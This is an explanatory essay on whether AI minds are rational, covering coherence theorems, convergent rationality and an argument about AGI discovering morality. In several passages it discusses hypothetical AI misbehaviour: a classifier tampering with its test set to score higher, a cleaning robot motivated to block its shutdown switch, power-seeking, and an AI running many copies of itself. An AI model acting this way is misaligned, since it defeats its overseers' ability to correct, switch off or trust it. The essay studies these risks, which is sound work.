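Manheim also estimated the share of possible chess players that play perfectly. He used Claude Shannon's figures of about 30 reasonable moves at each turn and 40 turns in a game. If one move in 30 is best each time, a player choosing at random finds all 40 with probability

(1/30)^40 ≈ 10^−59

which Manheim gives as roughly 10^−60.

This calculation covers only one game. A complete player also needs a move for every position that other opponents might reach, so the share that would play perfectly against everyone is much smaller. On the other hand, several moves may often be equally good. If three of the 30 moves were good enough at each turn, the probability for one game would rise to 10^−40, which is still negligible.

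Chess is too large to have been solved, so even the best engines may play imperfectly. An all-or-nothing count would then put them in the same category as a program that moves at random. *Most Minds are Irrational* reports an objection along these lines from Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of agents. She pointed out that slightly better play serves a player's objective slightly better, so a weaker player is still somewhat rational. For example, on the Elo scale, which estimates strength from results, a player rated 1800 can expect about 2% of the points against one rated 2500, but about 99% against one rated 1000.

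Manheim accepted that imperfect players can be somewhat rational but thought that almost all possible players would still achieve very little. He cited Brutus RND, a program that picks legal moves at random. It has a rating of 255 among amateur chess programs and only occasionally beats some of the worst of them. This is only one program in one pool of opponents, but like the count of preferences, it supports the conclusion that good players are rare even if rationality comes in degrees.

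### Minds that reject logic or never learn

The space of possible minds also contains agents that go wrong in their reasoning. People who discuss it have imagined three especially strange ones.

**A mind that rejects modus ponens.** Modus ponens is the rule that "B" follows from "if A, then B" and "A". In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise asks what to do about someone who accepts the premises but not the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts that too but still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to keep adding premises forever. Adding premises can't make a mind draw a conclusion if it never goes from premises to conclusions.

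A mind that reasons counter-inductively believes that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. It keeps reasoning this way even though the method has never worked, because it takes the past failures as evidence that the method will work now.

Suppose a monkey fills an urn with ten balls, choosing each one independently, with a probability of 1/4 that it is red. If the first three balls drawn are red, the probability that the fourth is red is still 1/4. This is correct for that urn, but a mind that treated everything this way would never learn from evidence.

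The last two can be coherent. If an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, the probability of drawing red starts at 1/2 and correctly falls to 2/7 after three red balls are removed. A counter-inductive mind could treat sunrises like draws from such an urn. Its credences would obey the probability calculus, and its preferences could be free of cycles, so it would pass Manheim's count but fail badly by the epistemic standard.

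One reply is that such things shouldn't count as minds. This fits Davidson's argument that a creature must be largely rational to have any beliefs. But if we exclude every agent that reasons badly, then all minds reason well by definition, and we learn nothing about what someone could build.

The reply is stronger if it rests on what a mind does rather than on which rules it accepts. We might require that wanting something make a mind more likely to get it. An agent that wants to live, knows that a drink is poisonous and therefore drinks it would fail this test and soon die. However, the test doesn't exclude a mind that reasons well about nearly everything but never changes its mind about one subject, such as the age of the earth. Such a mind is easier to imagine surviving than the three strange ones, and it is irrational only to a degree.

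### How the description changes the share

Manheim acknowledged that his results depend on how he defined the space of possible agents. He allowed arbitrary preferences between pairs of items and found that almost all agents were irrational. He could as easily have defined an agent's preferences as a ranking of the items, and then every agent would have been rational.

Small changes in the assumptions also change the rational share. If an agent may have no preference between two items, three items allow 27 sets of preferences instead of eight. Only two of the 27 contain a cycle, so the rational share rises from 75% to 93%. But if we also require that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C, six more sets fail and the share drops to 70%.

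In Manheim's version of chess, where an illegal move loses the game, each of White's 16 pieces could move to any of 63 other squares. This gives 1,008 possible first moves, only 20 of them legal, so about 98% of random players lose at once. If the rules allow only legal moves, none do. Manheim admitted that his setup was biased too, but argued that chess differs from the preference example because perfect play is computationally infeasible, so nobody could just as easily have assumed perfect players. He therefore relied on Shannon's figure for reasonable moves, which gives a tiny share without counting illegal ones.

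Even among players that make only legal moves, the share that is rational depends on whether we count players by their moves or by their programs. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly given enough time, and it might need only 10,000 bits of code. If we chose each bit by tossing a coin, the probability of getting that program would be about 10^−3,010. If we instead chose one of 30 moves at random in each of a million positions, and only one move was right each time, the probability of getting them all right would be about 10^−1,477,121. The program would take far too long to choose a move in a real game, so whether it counts as rational depends on whether time matters.

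Manheim hoped mathematicians could define a distance between agents and then ask how far a given agent is from the nearest rational one. Kosoy pointed out that calculating a share requires only a measure, a rule that gives a weight to each group of minds. But there are many possible measures, and the phrase "possible minds" doesn't specify which one to use.

### Why a share is not a probability of being built

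Even if everyone agreed on a measure of possible minds, the share that are rational would equal the probability of building a rational one only if builders chose at random according to that measure. Writers, for instance, try to make sense, so most hundred-letter strings in a library's books are meaningful even though most possible strings of that length are gibberish.

The same is true of the ten-item example. Suppose some process is ten million times as likely to produce any given consistent set of preferences as any given inconsistent one. Inconsistent sets outnumber consistent ones by about 9.7 million to one, so the process produces a consistent set just over half the time. A programmer can guarantee consistency by giving each item a different number and having the program choose the item with the higher number.

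The AI systems people have built are also far from random, and the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had hardly any cyclic preferences. Manheim himself wrote that we really want to know about the likely or plausible agents, and he suggested studying those produced by optimization processes such as training. Trained models generally score well on whatever they were rewarded for in training. But he warned that this score may differ from the goal the developers intended, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model pursues that goal well.

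The tiny share of possible minds that are rational still matters for explaining rational systems. If an agent has consistent preferences among a hundred items, chance can't plausibly explain it, so something must have selected or designed the agent to be that way. The probability that an AI system is rational therefore depends on what its developers select for and how well their methods work, and we can't learn either by counting possible minds.

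## Are AI developers aiming at rational programs?

AI developers mostly aim at programs that perform well, and they care about rationality as far as it improves performance. The usual definition of AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, doesn't require coherent preferences or sound reasoning. Some researchers still expect capable systems to become coherent, because incoherence puts a system at a disadvantage, but critics deny that any theorem guarantees this. Developers also have good reasons to build programs that sometimes choose what looks like the worse option.

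Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi begin their survey by saying that the goal is generally to make artificial agents as rational as possible, but soon add that this is seldom the goal because some irrationality is often desirable. Both statements can be true if "rational" means getting good results overall in the first and maximising expected utility at every step in the second.

### What training rewards

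The first stage of a language model's training rewards accurate prediction of text. The model's penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is

loss = −ln(probability it gave to the actual next word)

Suppose seven in ten writers who discuss a certain puzzle give the wrong answer, and nothing in the preceding text shows which kind of writer is speaking. A model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of

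−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.61

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 does far worse:

−0.7 × ln 0.01 − 0.3 × ln 0.99 = 3.23

At this stage, training favours the common mistake over the truth. A model that repeats the mistake may still be rational relative to its training objective. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that people would probably judge such a model boundedly rational if it produced rows of numbers instead of sentences.

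Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi ask whether this produces rational agents or only agents that appear rational to people. That depends partly on what the check covers. If it covers only the final answer, a model can earn the reward with a lucky guess.

Such rewards can still favour coherence indirectly. If a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same yes-or-no question, one of the answers is wrong, so a model that is always right never contradicts itself. But a model that gives the same wrong answer to both wordings is consistent and still earns no reward.

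### Does incoherence cost too much to last?

Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument that capable systems will become coherent. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he wrote that a system can always represent its preferences by the expectation of a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Yudkowsky argued similarly in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that if we can't see an agent's behaviour as maximising expected utility, we should be able to show that the agent is working against its own goals.

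The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts online as EJT, is the argument's best-known critic on this point. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs it using the idea of a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect that the agent cares about and better in none. The agent that paid three cents to trade from A back to A followed a dominated strategy, since it could have kept both A and the three cents. The argument runs:

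1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its behaviour fits the maximisation of some expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, the behaviour of sufficiently advanced artificial agents will fit the maximisation of some expected utility.

People who accept this conclusion often add that such agents will seek power and resist being shut down. This addition requires a further premise about what the agents value, because a utility function constructed from an agent's behaviour will fit whatever the agent does.

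Limiting what counts as an outcome can exclude copied functions. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) assigns value only to the state at a final time, in a model where each state and action completely determine the next state. Suppose a robot in this model ends up in the kitchen when it starts from the bedroom, though it could have reached the hall, and ends up in the hall when it starts from the study, though it could have reached the kitchen. A utility function over final states fits both choices only if it values the kitchen and the hall equally. The limit therefore rules out some functions, but one that gives every final state the same value still fits any behaviour.

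The second step is weaker than it looks. An agent loses nothing by being exploitable if nobody exploits it. AI Impacts acknowledges that the situations in which incoherence leads to worse choices may never arise, though it still argues against Shah that the coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Making a program more coherent also takes computation. If a shopping assistant loses a cent a month through inconsistent choices, its owner shouldn't spend a dollar's worth of computing time fixing them. A program can therefore be bounded-optimal and still slightly incoherent.

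### What the theorems leave out

EJT rejects the first step. Writers on AI have cited several theorems to support it, but he argues that none of them shows the link between failing to maximise expected utility and dominated strategies that the argument requires.

| Result | Conclusion | Why it doesn't establish the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms | It concerns axioms, not dominated strategies |
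| Savage's theorem | Much the same, but it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It concerns axioms, not dominated strategies |
| Dutch book argument | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief violate the probability axioms | It restricts beliefs and leaves preferences free |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It restricts beliefs and leaves preferences free |
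| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Continuity means that a small enough chance of something better or worse doesn't reverse a preference. EJT focuses on completeness, the requirement that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.

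Completeness requires more of an agent than choosing something whenever it has to. There are two ways to have no preference between options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and still prefer neither if a dollar is added to the egg. EJT calls this second case a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

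A trader might try to exploit the gap as follows:

1. The woman has the egg and a dollar. She doesn't prefer them to the album, so she trades them for the album.
2. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so she trades the album for the egg.

She has lost a dollar for nothing. But EJT points out that her preferences permitted these trades without requiring them. She can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Since she turned down the egg with the dollar, she refuses the egg without it and keeps the album.

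The rule never makes her act against her preferences if they are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose she gives up X for a choice between Y and Z. She would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires her to take Z. This would go against her preferences if she preferred Y to Z, but then Z would also be worse than X, and she wouldn't have given up X.

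John Wentworth had proposed a different rule, to trade only for something one strictly prefers. EJT objects that this rule fails when the offers improve. If the woman starts with the egg alone, and the trader will first offer the album for it and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, she refuses the first trade and never gets the dollar. Taken literally, EJT's own rule permits the same mistake, because when she keeps the egg she hasn't yet turned down anything better. To avoid every such loss, she would have to compare whole sequences of trades before starting.

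Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a stronger argument for completeness, in which the agent's preferences force it into the loss. He assumes that what is rational at a given point depends only on the options the agent can still reach, so the egg and dollar that the woman gave up are irrelevant to her later choices. EJT replies that, whatever rationality requires, an advanced AI might well take past options into account, since doing so would protect it from losses. Gustafsson's claim is about what agents ought to prefer, but the argument about AI depends on a prediction of what they will do.

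### Replies to the objection

One dispute in the discussion of EJT's post was mostly about the meaning of "coherence theorem". A critic thought the post's definition was too narrow and would count any proof that agents who follow certain principles have a certain property. EJT answered that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would qualify under that definition, but the first step of the argument would still be false.

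The same critic also suspected EJT of attacking a position that nobody held. An extremely powerful AI could satisfy the axioms in every situation except one that never comes up. No utility function would then represent its preferences, but this would hardly change people's worries about it. EJT replied that he was attacking the weaker claim that every such agent would be exposed in at least one situation. The critic's point still matters for safety, because an agent that is coherent nearly all the time may behave much like one that is always coherent.

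Another commenter tried to supply the missing theorem by assuming that an agent with no preference between two goods wouldn't object to swapping them, so they could be swapped in whatever direction would complete a money pump. But such an agent can still prefer not to lose money, which gives it a reason to object.

A more interesting reply is that an agent who follows EJT's rule may eventually seem to have complete preferences. She has to remember what she turned down, and the more she has turned down, the more often her past refusals determine her next choice. But her apparent preferences would depend partly on the order in which the offers arrived, so two agents with the same gaps in their preferences could seem to want different things.

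The objection removes a guarantee, but it doesn't settle what training actually produces. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices, which couldn't reveal a preferential gap. When GPT-4o answered "no preference" in Khan and colleagues' study, that could mean indifference or a gap. Researchers could distinguish the two by slightly improving one of the options and asking again.

### Convergent rationality

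Even if no theorem shows that capable systems must be coherent, training or self-improvement might make them more coherent. In *Let's talk about convergent rationality*, Krueger discusses the thesis that systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. By "rational" he means roughly that they choose actions for their consequences. He suspected the thesis was wrong, at least in its strong form, but thought it lay behind many disagreements about AI risk.

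His main example is a program that learns to classify things and that its developers score on accuracy. Suppose the test consists of 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and 100 of them are so blurred that the program can only guess. It can expect at most 95% accuracy. If it could replace the test with photographs of only cats, it could score 100% by always answering "cat". A program that wanted a high score and considered every means of getting one would tamper with the test. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they can. According to the strong form of the thesis, they would start to, given enough capacity and pressure.

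One commenter argued that agents tend to lose their flaws when they redesign themselves. An agent might be perfectly rational except that its designers made it permanently certain that 51 is prime. If it builds a successor, it sees no need to include this certainty, because it expects any good reasoner to discover that 51 is prime. The successor works out that 51 is 3 × 17, so the error disappears even though the original agent never noticed it.

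An agent can become consistent without becoming sensible, though. Another commenter described an agent that at every moment cares only about the next hour. It would build a successor that cares only about the first hour after the successor's creation. The successor's goal would stay fixed, but it might still be devoting all its resources to that hour long after the hour had ended.

Krueger's main argument against the thesis was that rationality seems to be largely a design choice. Developers can make agents short-sighted or give them a faulty model of their surroundings. An imperfect agent may want to improve itself but be unable to get past certain limits, just as someone who keeps adding one never gets beyond the finite numbers. But limits that designers impose can also fail. OpenAI reported that one of its simulated robots, whose network had no memory, sometimes seemed to store information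 in the position of its arms.

Krueger found that the strongest argument for the thesis concerns what he and others call inner optimisers. If a task is complicated enough, the simplest program that performs it well may be one that searches for ways to reach a goal. A training process that selects for any program that works could then produce a goal-directed one without anybody intending it. He counted this worry as a version of convergent rationality.

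Shah thought that advanced AI systems would probably be goal-directed because people want to get things done and will use AI to do them, although his essay denies that coherence implies goal-directed behaviour. He noted that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't establish this conclusion, and that people also build useful systems that aren't goal-directed, such as Google Maps. The person and the AI have to pursue a goal together, but the person can supply it, as a driver using a map does. Nobody yet knew how to divide the work this way when the AI is far more intelligent than its user, but researchers had some idea of how to build goal-directed systems.

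Krueger agreed that people's incentives to build goal-directed systems were a larger source of risk, but he wanted to keep the two ideas apart. They have different practical consequences. If systems pursue goals because developers choose to build them that way, developers can look for alternatives. Shah suggested a system that takes a new instruction every day and plans only for that day, though he thought powerful planning over even one day was probably unsafe. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) discussed alternatives more broadly. If systems drift towards pursuing goals without anyone intending it, developers could all act in good faith and still fail to prevent it.

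Shah doubted that the thesis had much content once one separated "capable" and "rational" from what people want systems to do. Krueger conceded that nobody had yet stated it precisely enough to accept or reject. One commenter thought this uncertainty was a reason for caution, because even a 1% chance that the thesis is true might have most of the same strategic implications as certainty.

### Why would anyone build an irrational AI?

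Some programs that look irrational serve their designers well. To check whether such a program is really flawed, one can ask whether the fault lies in a single act, in the whole policy or only in the observer's standard. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite a proposal by Masters and Sardina (2021) to reserve "irrational" for behaviour that would be suboptimal whatever the goal. That is too strict if any goal is allowed, because any behaviour is optimal for a goal copied from the behaviour itself. The cases below therefore take the program's task as fixed.

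Many learning programs sometimes act at random in order to discover something better. Suppose a delivery robot knows ten routes and usually takes the one it believes is fastest, but one time in ten picks from all ten at random. The random pick is sometimes the favourite anyway, so the robot takes a route that it believes is worse with probability

0.1 × 9/10 = 0.09

Suppose the favourite takes 20 minutes and the other nine used to take 30, but roadworks have ended and one of them now takes 15. Without exploring, the robot would never find out. With exploration, its average time until it tries the improved route is

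0.91 × 20 + 0.08 × 30 + 0.01 × 15 = 20.75 minutes

and afterwards, if one trip is enough to convince it, the average is

0.91 × 15 + 0.08 × 30 + 0.01 × 20 = 16.25 minutes

The robot needs about 100 deliveries to find the route and loses about 75 minutes in total, which it recovers within the next 20 deliveries. A 30-minute trip is therefore a bad choice for one parcel but part of a good policy. The policy itself is bad if the robot's owner will scrap it tomorrow or if the roads never change.

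A perfectly rational robot wouldn't explore at random, since it would work out which route was most worth trying. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, Icard (2021) argued that randomising can still make sense because computation uses resources and memory is limited. Random exploration is often inefficient because it keeps returning to options the program has already tried. Whether it is the best policy for a given machine thus depends on how much computation and memory a more careful search would need.

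Randomness can also help a program that faces an opponent. Suppose a security robot can guard one of two gates each night. A burglar who finds the west gate unguarded takes goods worth 3, and one who finds the east gate unguarded takes goods worth 1. If the robot always guards the west gate, the burglar will learn to use the east gate and take 1 every night. If the robot instead guards the west gate with probability 0.75, the burglar can expect

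at the west gate: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

at the east gate: 0.75 × 1 = 0.75

This is the lowest loss that the robot can guarantee. If the burglar also plays his best strategy, which is to try the west gate a quarter of the time, the robot's expected loss is 0.75 whichever gate it guards. So neither its policy nor the single act of leaving the more valuable gate unguarded is irrational, and an observer who thinks that act is a mistake is applying the wrong standard.

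The verdict changes if the burglar isn't a careful player. If he tries the east gate every night out of habit, the robot still loses 0.75 a night on average, though it could lose nothing by guarding that gate. But if it switches to doing so and he notices, he can take 3 from the west gate. So it matters how likely the opponent is to play rationally. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a method by Ganzfried (2023) that uses an estimate of that likelihood to balance an equilibrium strategy against one that guards against the worst case.

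Programs that could cooperate sometimes get stuck in a mediocre arrangement. Suppose two programs score 1 each when both use an old file format, 2 each when both use a new one, and nothing when they use different formats. Neither gains by switching alone. If each tries the new format in a tenth of their exchanges, both will use it in about one exchange in a hundred, and they can then learn that it is better. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that Goto and colleagues (2012) built learning agents that escape from poor equilibria by taking low-value actions with a set probability, and called this behaviour partially irrational. As with the delivery robot, most individual experiments fail, but the policy may still be worthwhile.

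A program designed to predict human choices can be correct when it reproduces human mistakes. Suppose a company trains a program to predict how people will answer the question about Linda the bank teller. If the program predicts the usual mistake, its prediction is correct, and the incoherence is in the judgments of the people it describes. If the company later uses the same program to give advice on probabilities, the same answer is an error.

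Predicting people well seems to require attention to their particular mistakes. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that models which treat human errors as random noise do significantly worse than models which include systematic biases. Some apparent biases may also be useful to the program itself. Chen and colleagues (2020) showed that when information is very noisy, comparing options with one another can work better than calculating a value for each, although people often regard the habit as irrational. A learning agent acquired this habit while maximising its total reward, so its policy was sound by its own measure.

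A last kind of agent is deliberately designed to have incomplete preferences. After criticising the coherence argument, EJT proposed this design as a way to build agents that people can shut down. He worries that a useful agent with complete preferences will often care whether somebody presses its shutdown button. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot may switch it off at noon or let it run until six. If the robot prefers to run until six, it has a reason to stop the owner from switching it off.

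Making the robot indifferent between blocking the switch and leaving it alone would be fragile. If blocking the switch let it clean one extra room, that small gain would break the tie. With a preferential gap, the extra room need not make blocking the switch better, just as the dollar didn't make the egg better than the album. But a gap leaves both options open, so the designer needs a further rule to stop the robot from choosing to block the switch. Critics of EJT's post had also challenged him to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem foolish, and the robot example only sketches such a system.

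None of this robot's individual choices has to go against its preferences, and with suitable rules its policy can avoid dominated strategies. It is irrational only if rationality requires complete preferences, as Gustafsson argues it does. An owner who wants to be able to switch the robot off at noon might agree that it is irrational and still build it.

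## Can "AGI research aims at rational minds" carry an argument?

The claim that AGI research aims at rational minds can support an argument only if "rational" keeps the same meaning throughout. In 2013, a commenter used the claim to argue that an AGI might work out morality for itself, but no single meaning of "rational" makes every premise of that argument plausible. People who argue that a rational AI would be a dangerous maximiser often change the meaning in a similar way, although a more modest version of their argument avoids this.

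### An AGI that works out morality

The argument appeared in the comments on Chris Hallquist's November 2013 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*. Hallquist was defending a claim from Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that for every argument, there is some possible mind it wouldn't convince. Yudkowsky imagined a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out from beneath the transistor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. Whether an argument convinces a mind therefore depends on how the mind works.

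The commenter thought this missed the point, because developers aren't trying to build minds of that sort. The argument has three premises:

1. Many possible minds are rational and open to persuasion.
2. AGI research aims at such minds.
3. Morality can be worked out by reasoning, or put as a persuasive argument.

If all three premises are true, an AGI might work out morality for itself, without anyone programming it in. Critics kept denying that many minds are rational and persuadable, but hardly ever denied that reasoning can settle morality. The proponent found this odd, because the claim about minds seemed the safest of the three and the claim about morality the most doubtful.

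Another commenter distinguished an argument that would convince anything, even a rock, from one that would convince any "sufficiently sane/intelligent" mind. No argument would convince a rock, but the arguments for relativity may convince every sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. A critic suspected that this was true only by definition. The reply was that a sane mind is one that tends to draw true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. On that definition, we have to find out which arguments sane minds accept, so the claim isn't circular. But the claim extends to morality only if moral conclusions can be true and evidence can support them.

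A third commenter proposed calling a mind sufficiently sane or intelligent if it is effective enough in the real world to threaten the speaker's values, and accepted that a flu virus would qualify. Someone then jokingly asked how the project to teach the flu virus mathematics was going. This is a real difficulty for the argument, because something can be very effective and still be impossible to persuade.

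### "Effective" or "like a human"?

A critic made the same complaint directly, writing that "rational" could mean "effective" or "like a human", but not both. The proponent replied that it could mean both, since some humans are effective. The critic said this was like proving that the area of every quadrilateral is the square of its side because some quadrilaterals are squares.

The critic was right that the inference fails, because the fact that some effective minds are like ours doesn't show that the next one will be. The proponent then asked whether "rational" could be defined as "effective and like a human". The critic allowed this, but pointed out that AGI research would then have to be aiming at humanlike minds, and actual research didn't work that way. The new definition makes the inference valid, but it also makes the premise that AGI research aims at rational minds false.

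Some evidence from the time supports the critic. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), which took place nine days before Hallquist's essay appeared, includes a prediction that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms. (MIRI is a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and a kluge is a clumsy assembly that happens to work.) A kluge might be effective, but nobody would expect it to reason as a person does.

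Language models have since made this less clear. They learn from human writing and can discuss morality in human terms, which no one would have expected from the critic's remark about AI research. But many of their errors are unlike people's, and developers mostly reward them for performing well.

The proponent also observed that an AGI has to be at least instrumentally rational to be good at things, and that it may be rational in other ways as well. That is true, but the argument about morality depends on those other ways, so the proponent has to give a reason to expect an AGI to be rational in them.

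### Rationality as a goal in itself

When pressed to explain what "rational" did mean, the proponent said that an AI could have rationality as a goal, meaning the standards that people set for themselves when they try to be more rational, such as consistency, avoiding bias and basing beliefs on evidence. An agent with this goal would value these things for their own sake, not only as a means to something else. For example, a woman might enjoy telling people that her great-grandfather was a count. If she checks the parish records even though nothing depends on the answer and she would rather the story were true, she has this goal at least a little.

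Such an agent seems more likely to discover morality than a merely effective one, because it might examine its own goals and give up any it found no good reason to pursue. The proponent also thought it would be easier to aim for, because there are far fewer ways to be unbiased than to be biased. The proponent saw the "friendliness" that Yudkowsky wanted to build into AI as a complicated and arbitrary set of biases.

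One critic asked whether the proponent would want to be highly rational while at the mercy of a nearly all-powerful tormentor who made every project fail. Few people would, which suggests that we value rationality largely for what it gets us. The proponent answered that valuing rationality doesn't mean valuing nothing else. This is fair, since someone can value rationality for itself and still hate being tormented. The critic later asked what an agent with no goal except rationality would do, and the proponent replied without saying. If the agent has other goals, its behaviour will depend on those goals, which somebody has to choose.

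The critic's main objection was that minds friendly to humans occupy such a small part of the space of possible minds that developers will probably miss it even if they aim at it. The side of a barn is easy to hit from a hundred paces, but a dime stuck to the barn isn't. Suppose that side measures ten metres by five, and the dime is 1.8 centimetres across. A shot that lands at random on the barn hits the dime about once in 200,000 times. If a marksman aims at the dime, but his shots scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction, he hits it with probability

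1 − e^(−0.9² / (2 × 10²)) ≈ 0.004

Aiming makes him about 800 times as likely to hit the dime, but he still misses 249 times out of 250. If his scatter were one centimetre, he would hit it a third of the time.

The proponent was right that a kind of mind's share of all possible minds isn't the probability of building one, and the critic was right that good intentions don't guarantee success. The chance of success depends on how accurate the aim is relative to the size of the target, and neither side had a figure for either.

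The proponent replied that the target was larger than the critic supposed. The aim was a mind with a general ability to reason and a general morality, which would treat well whoever it lived among, whether humans or aliens. This reply helps only if there is a general morality and following it would be good for us. Someone in another discussion pointed out that eliminating humanity might conceivably be right under a universal ethics.

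The proponent also thought that a failed attempt at a rational AI would be fairly harmless, because it would produce an idiot and not an evil genius. That depends on how the attempt fails. A program that can't draw conclusions from evidence won't accomplish much. But developers could make an AI effective without making it care about rationality for its own sake, and that failure wouldn't make it stupid.

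### The premises under four meanings

The debate used at least four meanings of "rational". We can take each in turn and see how it affects the premises. The last column covers whether a mind that is rational in that sense could discover morality, if there is any to discover, and whether it would then act on it.

| Meaning of "rational" | Are many such minds open to moral persuasion? | Does AGI research aim at them? | Could they work out morality and act on it? |
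|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Only when changing their minds serves their goals | Yes | They could learn what people call moral, but would act on it only when it paid |
| Coherent | Some may be, but not because they are coherent | Indirectly, as far as incoherence harms performance | Only if their initial beliefs and preferences led them there |
| Responsive to evidence | Yes about facts, and about morality if evidence bears on it | Largely, since accurate beliefs help with most tasks | They could come to know moral truths without acting on them |
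| Valuing rationality for itself | Probably, and perhaps about their own goals too | Rarely, if ever | They are the best candidates, if reasoning can settle what to want |

No row makes all the premises plausible. The premise that AGI research aims at rational minds is most plausible if "rational" means effective, but effective minds have the least reason to listen to moral arguments. Hardly anyone is trying to build minds that value rationality for itself, which are the most likely to listen.

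**Effective minds.** The proponent argued that effective agents might need morality because agents that live in a society, can hurt or please one another and share limited resources will need some rules for getting along. A critic replied that this works only for agents about as powerful as an ordinary citizen. An AI might earn a lot of money, buy computers and run many copies of itself, and it would then need others' cooperation less. Another critic suggested that an agent shaped by a society in which it was by far the strongest might arrive at a conqueror's morality, taking as much as it could from everyone else without ruining them.

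Two perfectly coherent minds can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started with different beliefs. A counter-inductive mind, for example, can be coherent and still become less confident with each sunrise that the sun will rise again.

Coherence may even prevent moral persuasion. A moral realist (someone who believes moral questions have objective answers) wrote in a comment on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that it would be a big mistake to build an agent that maximises a utility function, because such an agent never changes its utility function and so can never change its mind about ethics. The commenter preferred to teach an AI what people think is right and wrong and let it figure out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would run while the AI made that judgement, and where the code would come from. The commenter replied that if we already knew the code,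 the AI wouldn't be more intelligent than we are. But that doesn't explain why the AI's conclusions would be moral. Programmers can explain why a chess engine tries to win even when they can't predict its next move.

**Minds that respond to evidence.** One of Hallquist's commenters gave an example of evidence bearing on morality. If you learn that a child is hiding in a barrel, you should become much more confident that you shouldn't use the barrel for target practice. The commenter granted that this assumes harming children is wrong, but noted that learning about facts also relies on earlier beliefs. Evidence can therefore change the moral beliefs of a mind that already has some, but the example doesn't show that a mind with none would acquire the right ones.

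The proponent later described the argument more modestly. It didn't assume that morality is objective, only that this has some probability, which people who estimate the risk from AI ought to take into account. Suppose there is a 20% chance that reasoning can settle morality. If it can, suppose there is a 25% chance that developers build an AGI that values rationality for itself, and then a 50% chance that this AGI discovers morality and acts on it. The probability that all of this happens is

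0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.025

or 2.5%. The argument would then justify a small reduction in someone's estimate of the risk. The reduction could be large only if all three figures were high.

### Is "rational" too vague, or does it change its meaning?

The trouble with the argument is that people disagree about which distinction "rational" marks, and removing the word's vagueness wouldn't settle that. Suppose we stipulate that an AI is effective if it completes at least 90% of a certain list of tasks. We would then know exactly which AIs are effective, but we still wouldn't know why an effective AI should listen to a moral argument. Supervaluation doesn't help either, because it considers different ways of making a single distinction precise.

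The argument uses "rational" in two senses. "AGI research aims at rational minds" sounds true because developers want effective programs. When we hear "Rational minds are open to persuasion", we agree because we think of reasonable people, who listen to arguments and sometimes admit they were wrong. Since the premises use the word differently, they don't show that AGI research aims at minds that are open to persuasion.

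Choosing a definition can expose this mistake but can't repair the argument. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that it is futile to settle a problem by redefining "rational" so that one's preferred answer is rational by definition. Other people will only ask why they should care about the definition. If the proponent defined "rational" to include being moral, every rational AGI would be moral, but we would have no reason to think that anyone was building one.

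### The orthogonality thesis

An AGI that discovered a moral truth might still not care about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis is named after directions at right angles because, on this view, intelligence and final goals can vary independently.

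One of Hallquist's commenters gave a simple argument for a version of the thesis. If we have a method for predicting which actions cause which outcomes, we can write a program that uses it to bring about any outcome we choose. Suppose a delivery company's program accurately predicts the results of three plans.

| Plan | Parcels delivered | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 litres |
| B | 90 | 60 litres |
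| C | 40 | 10 litres |

If the program's goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible, it picks plan A. If the goal is to save fuel, it picks plan C, and if the goal is to burn fuel, it picks plan B. Its predictions are equally accurate in all three cases. Telling the program that wasting fuel is wrong won't make it abandon plan B, because accepting that claim wouldn't help it burn more fuel.

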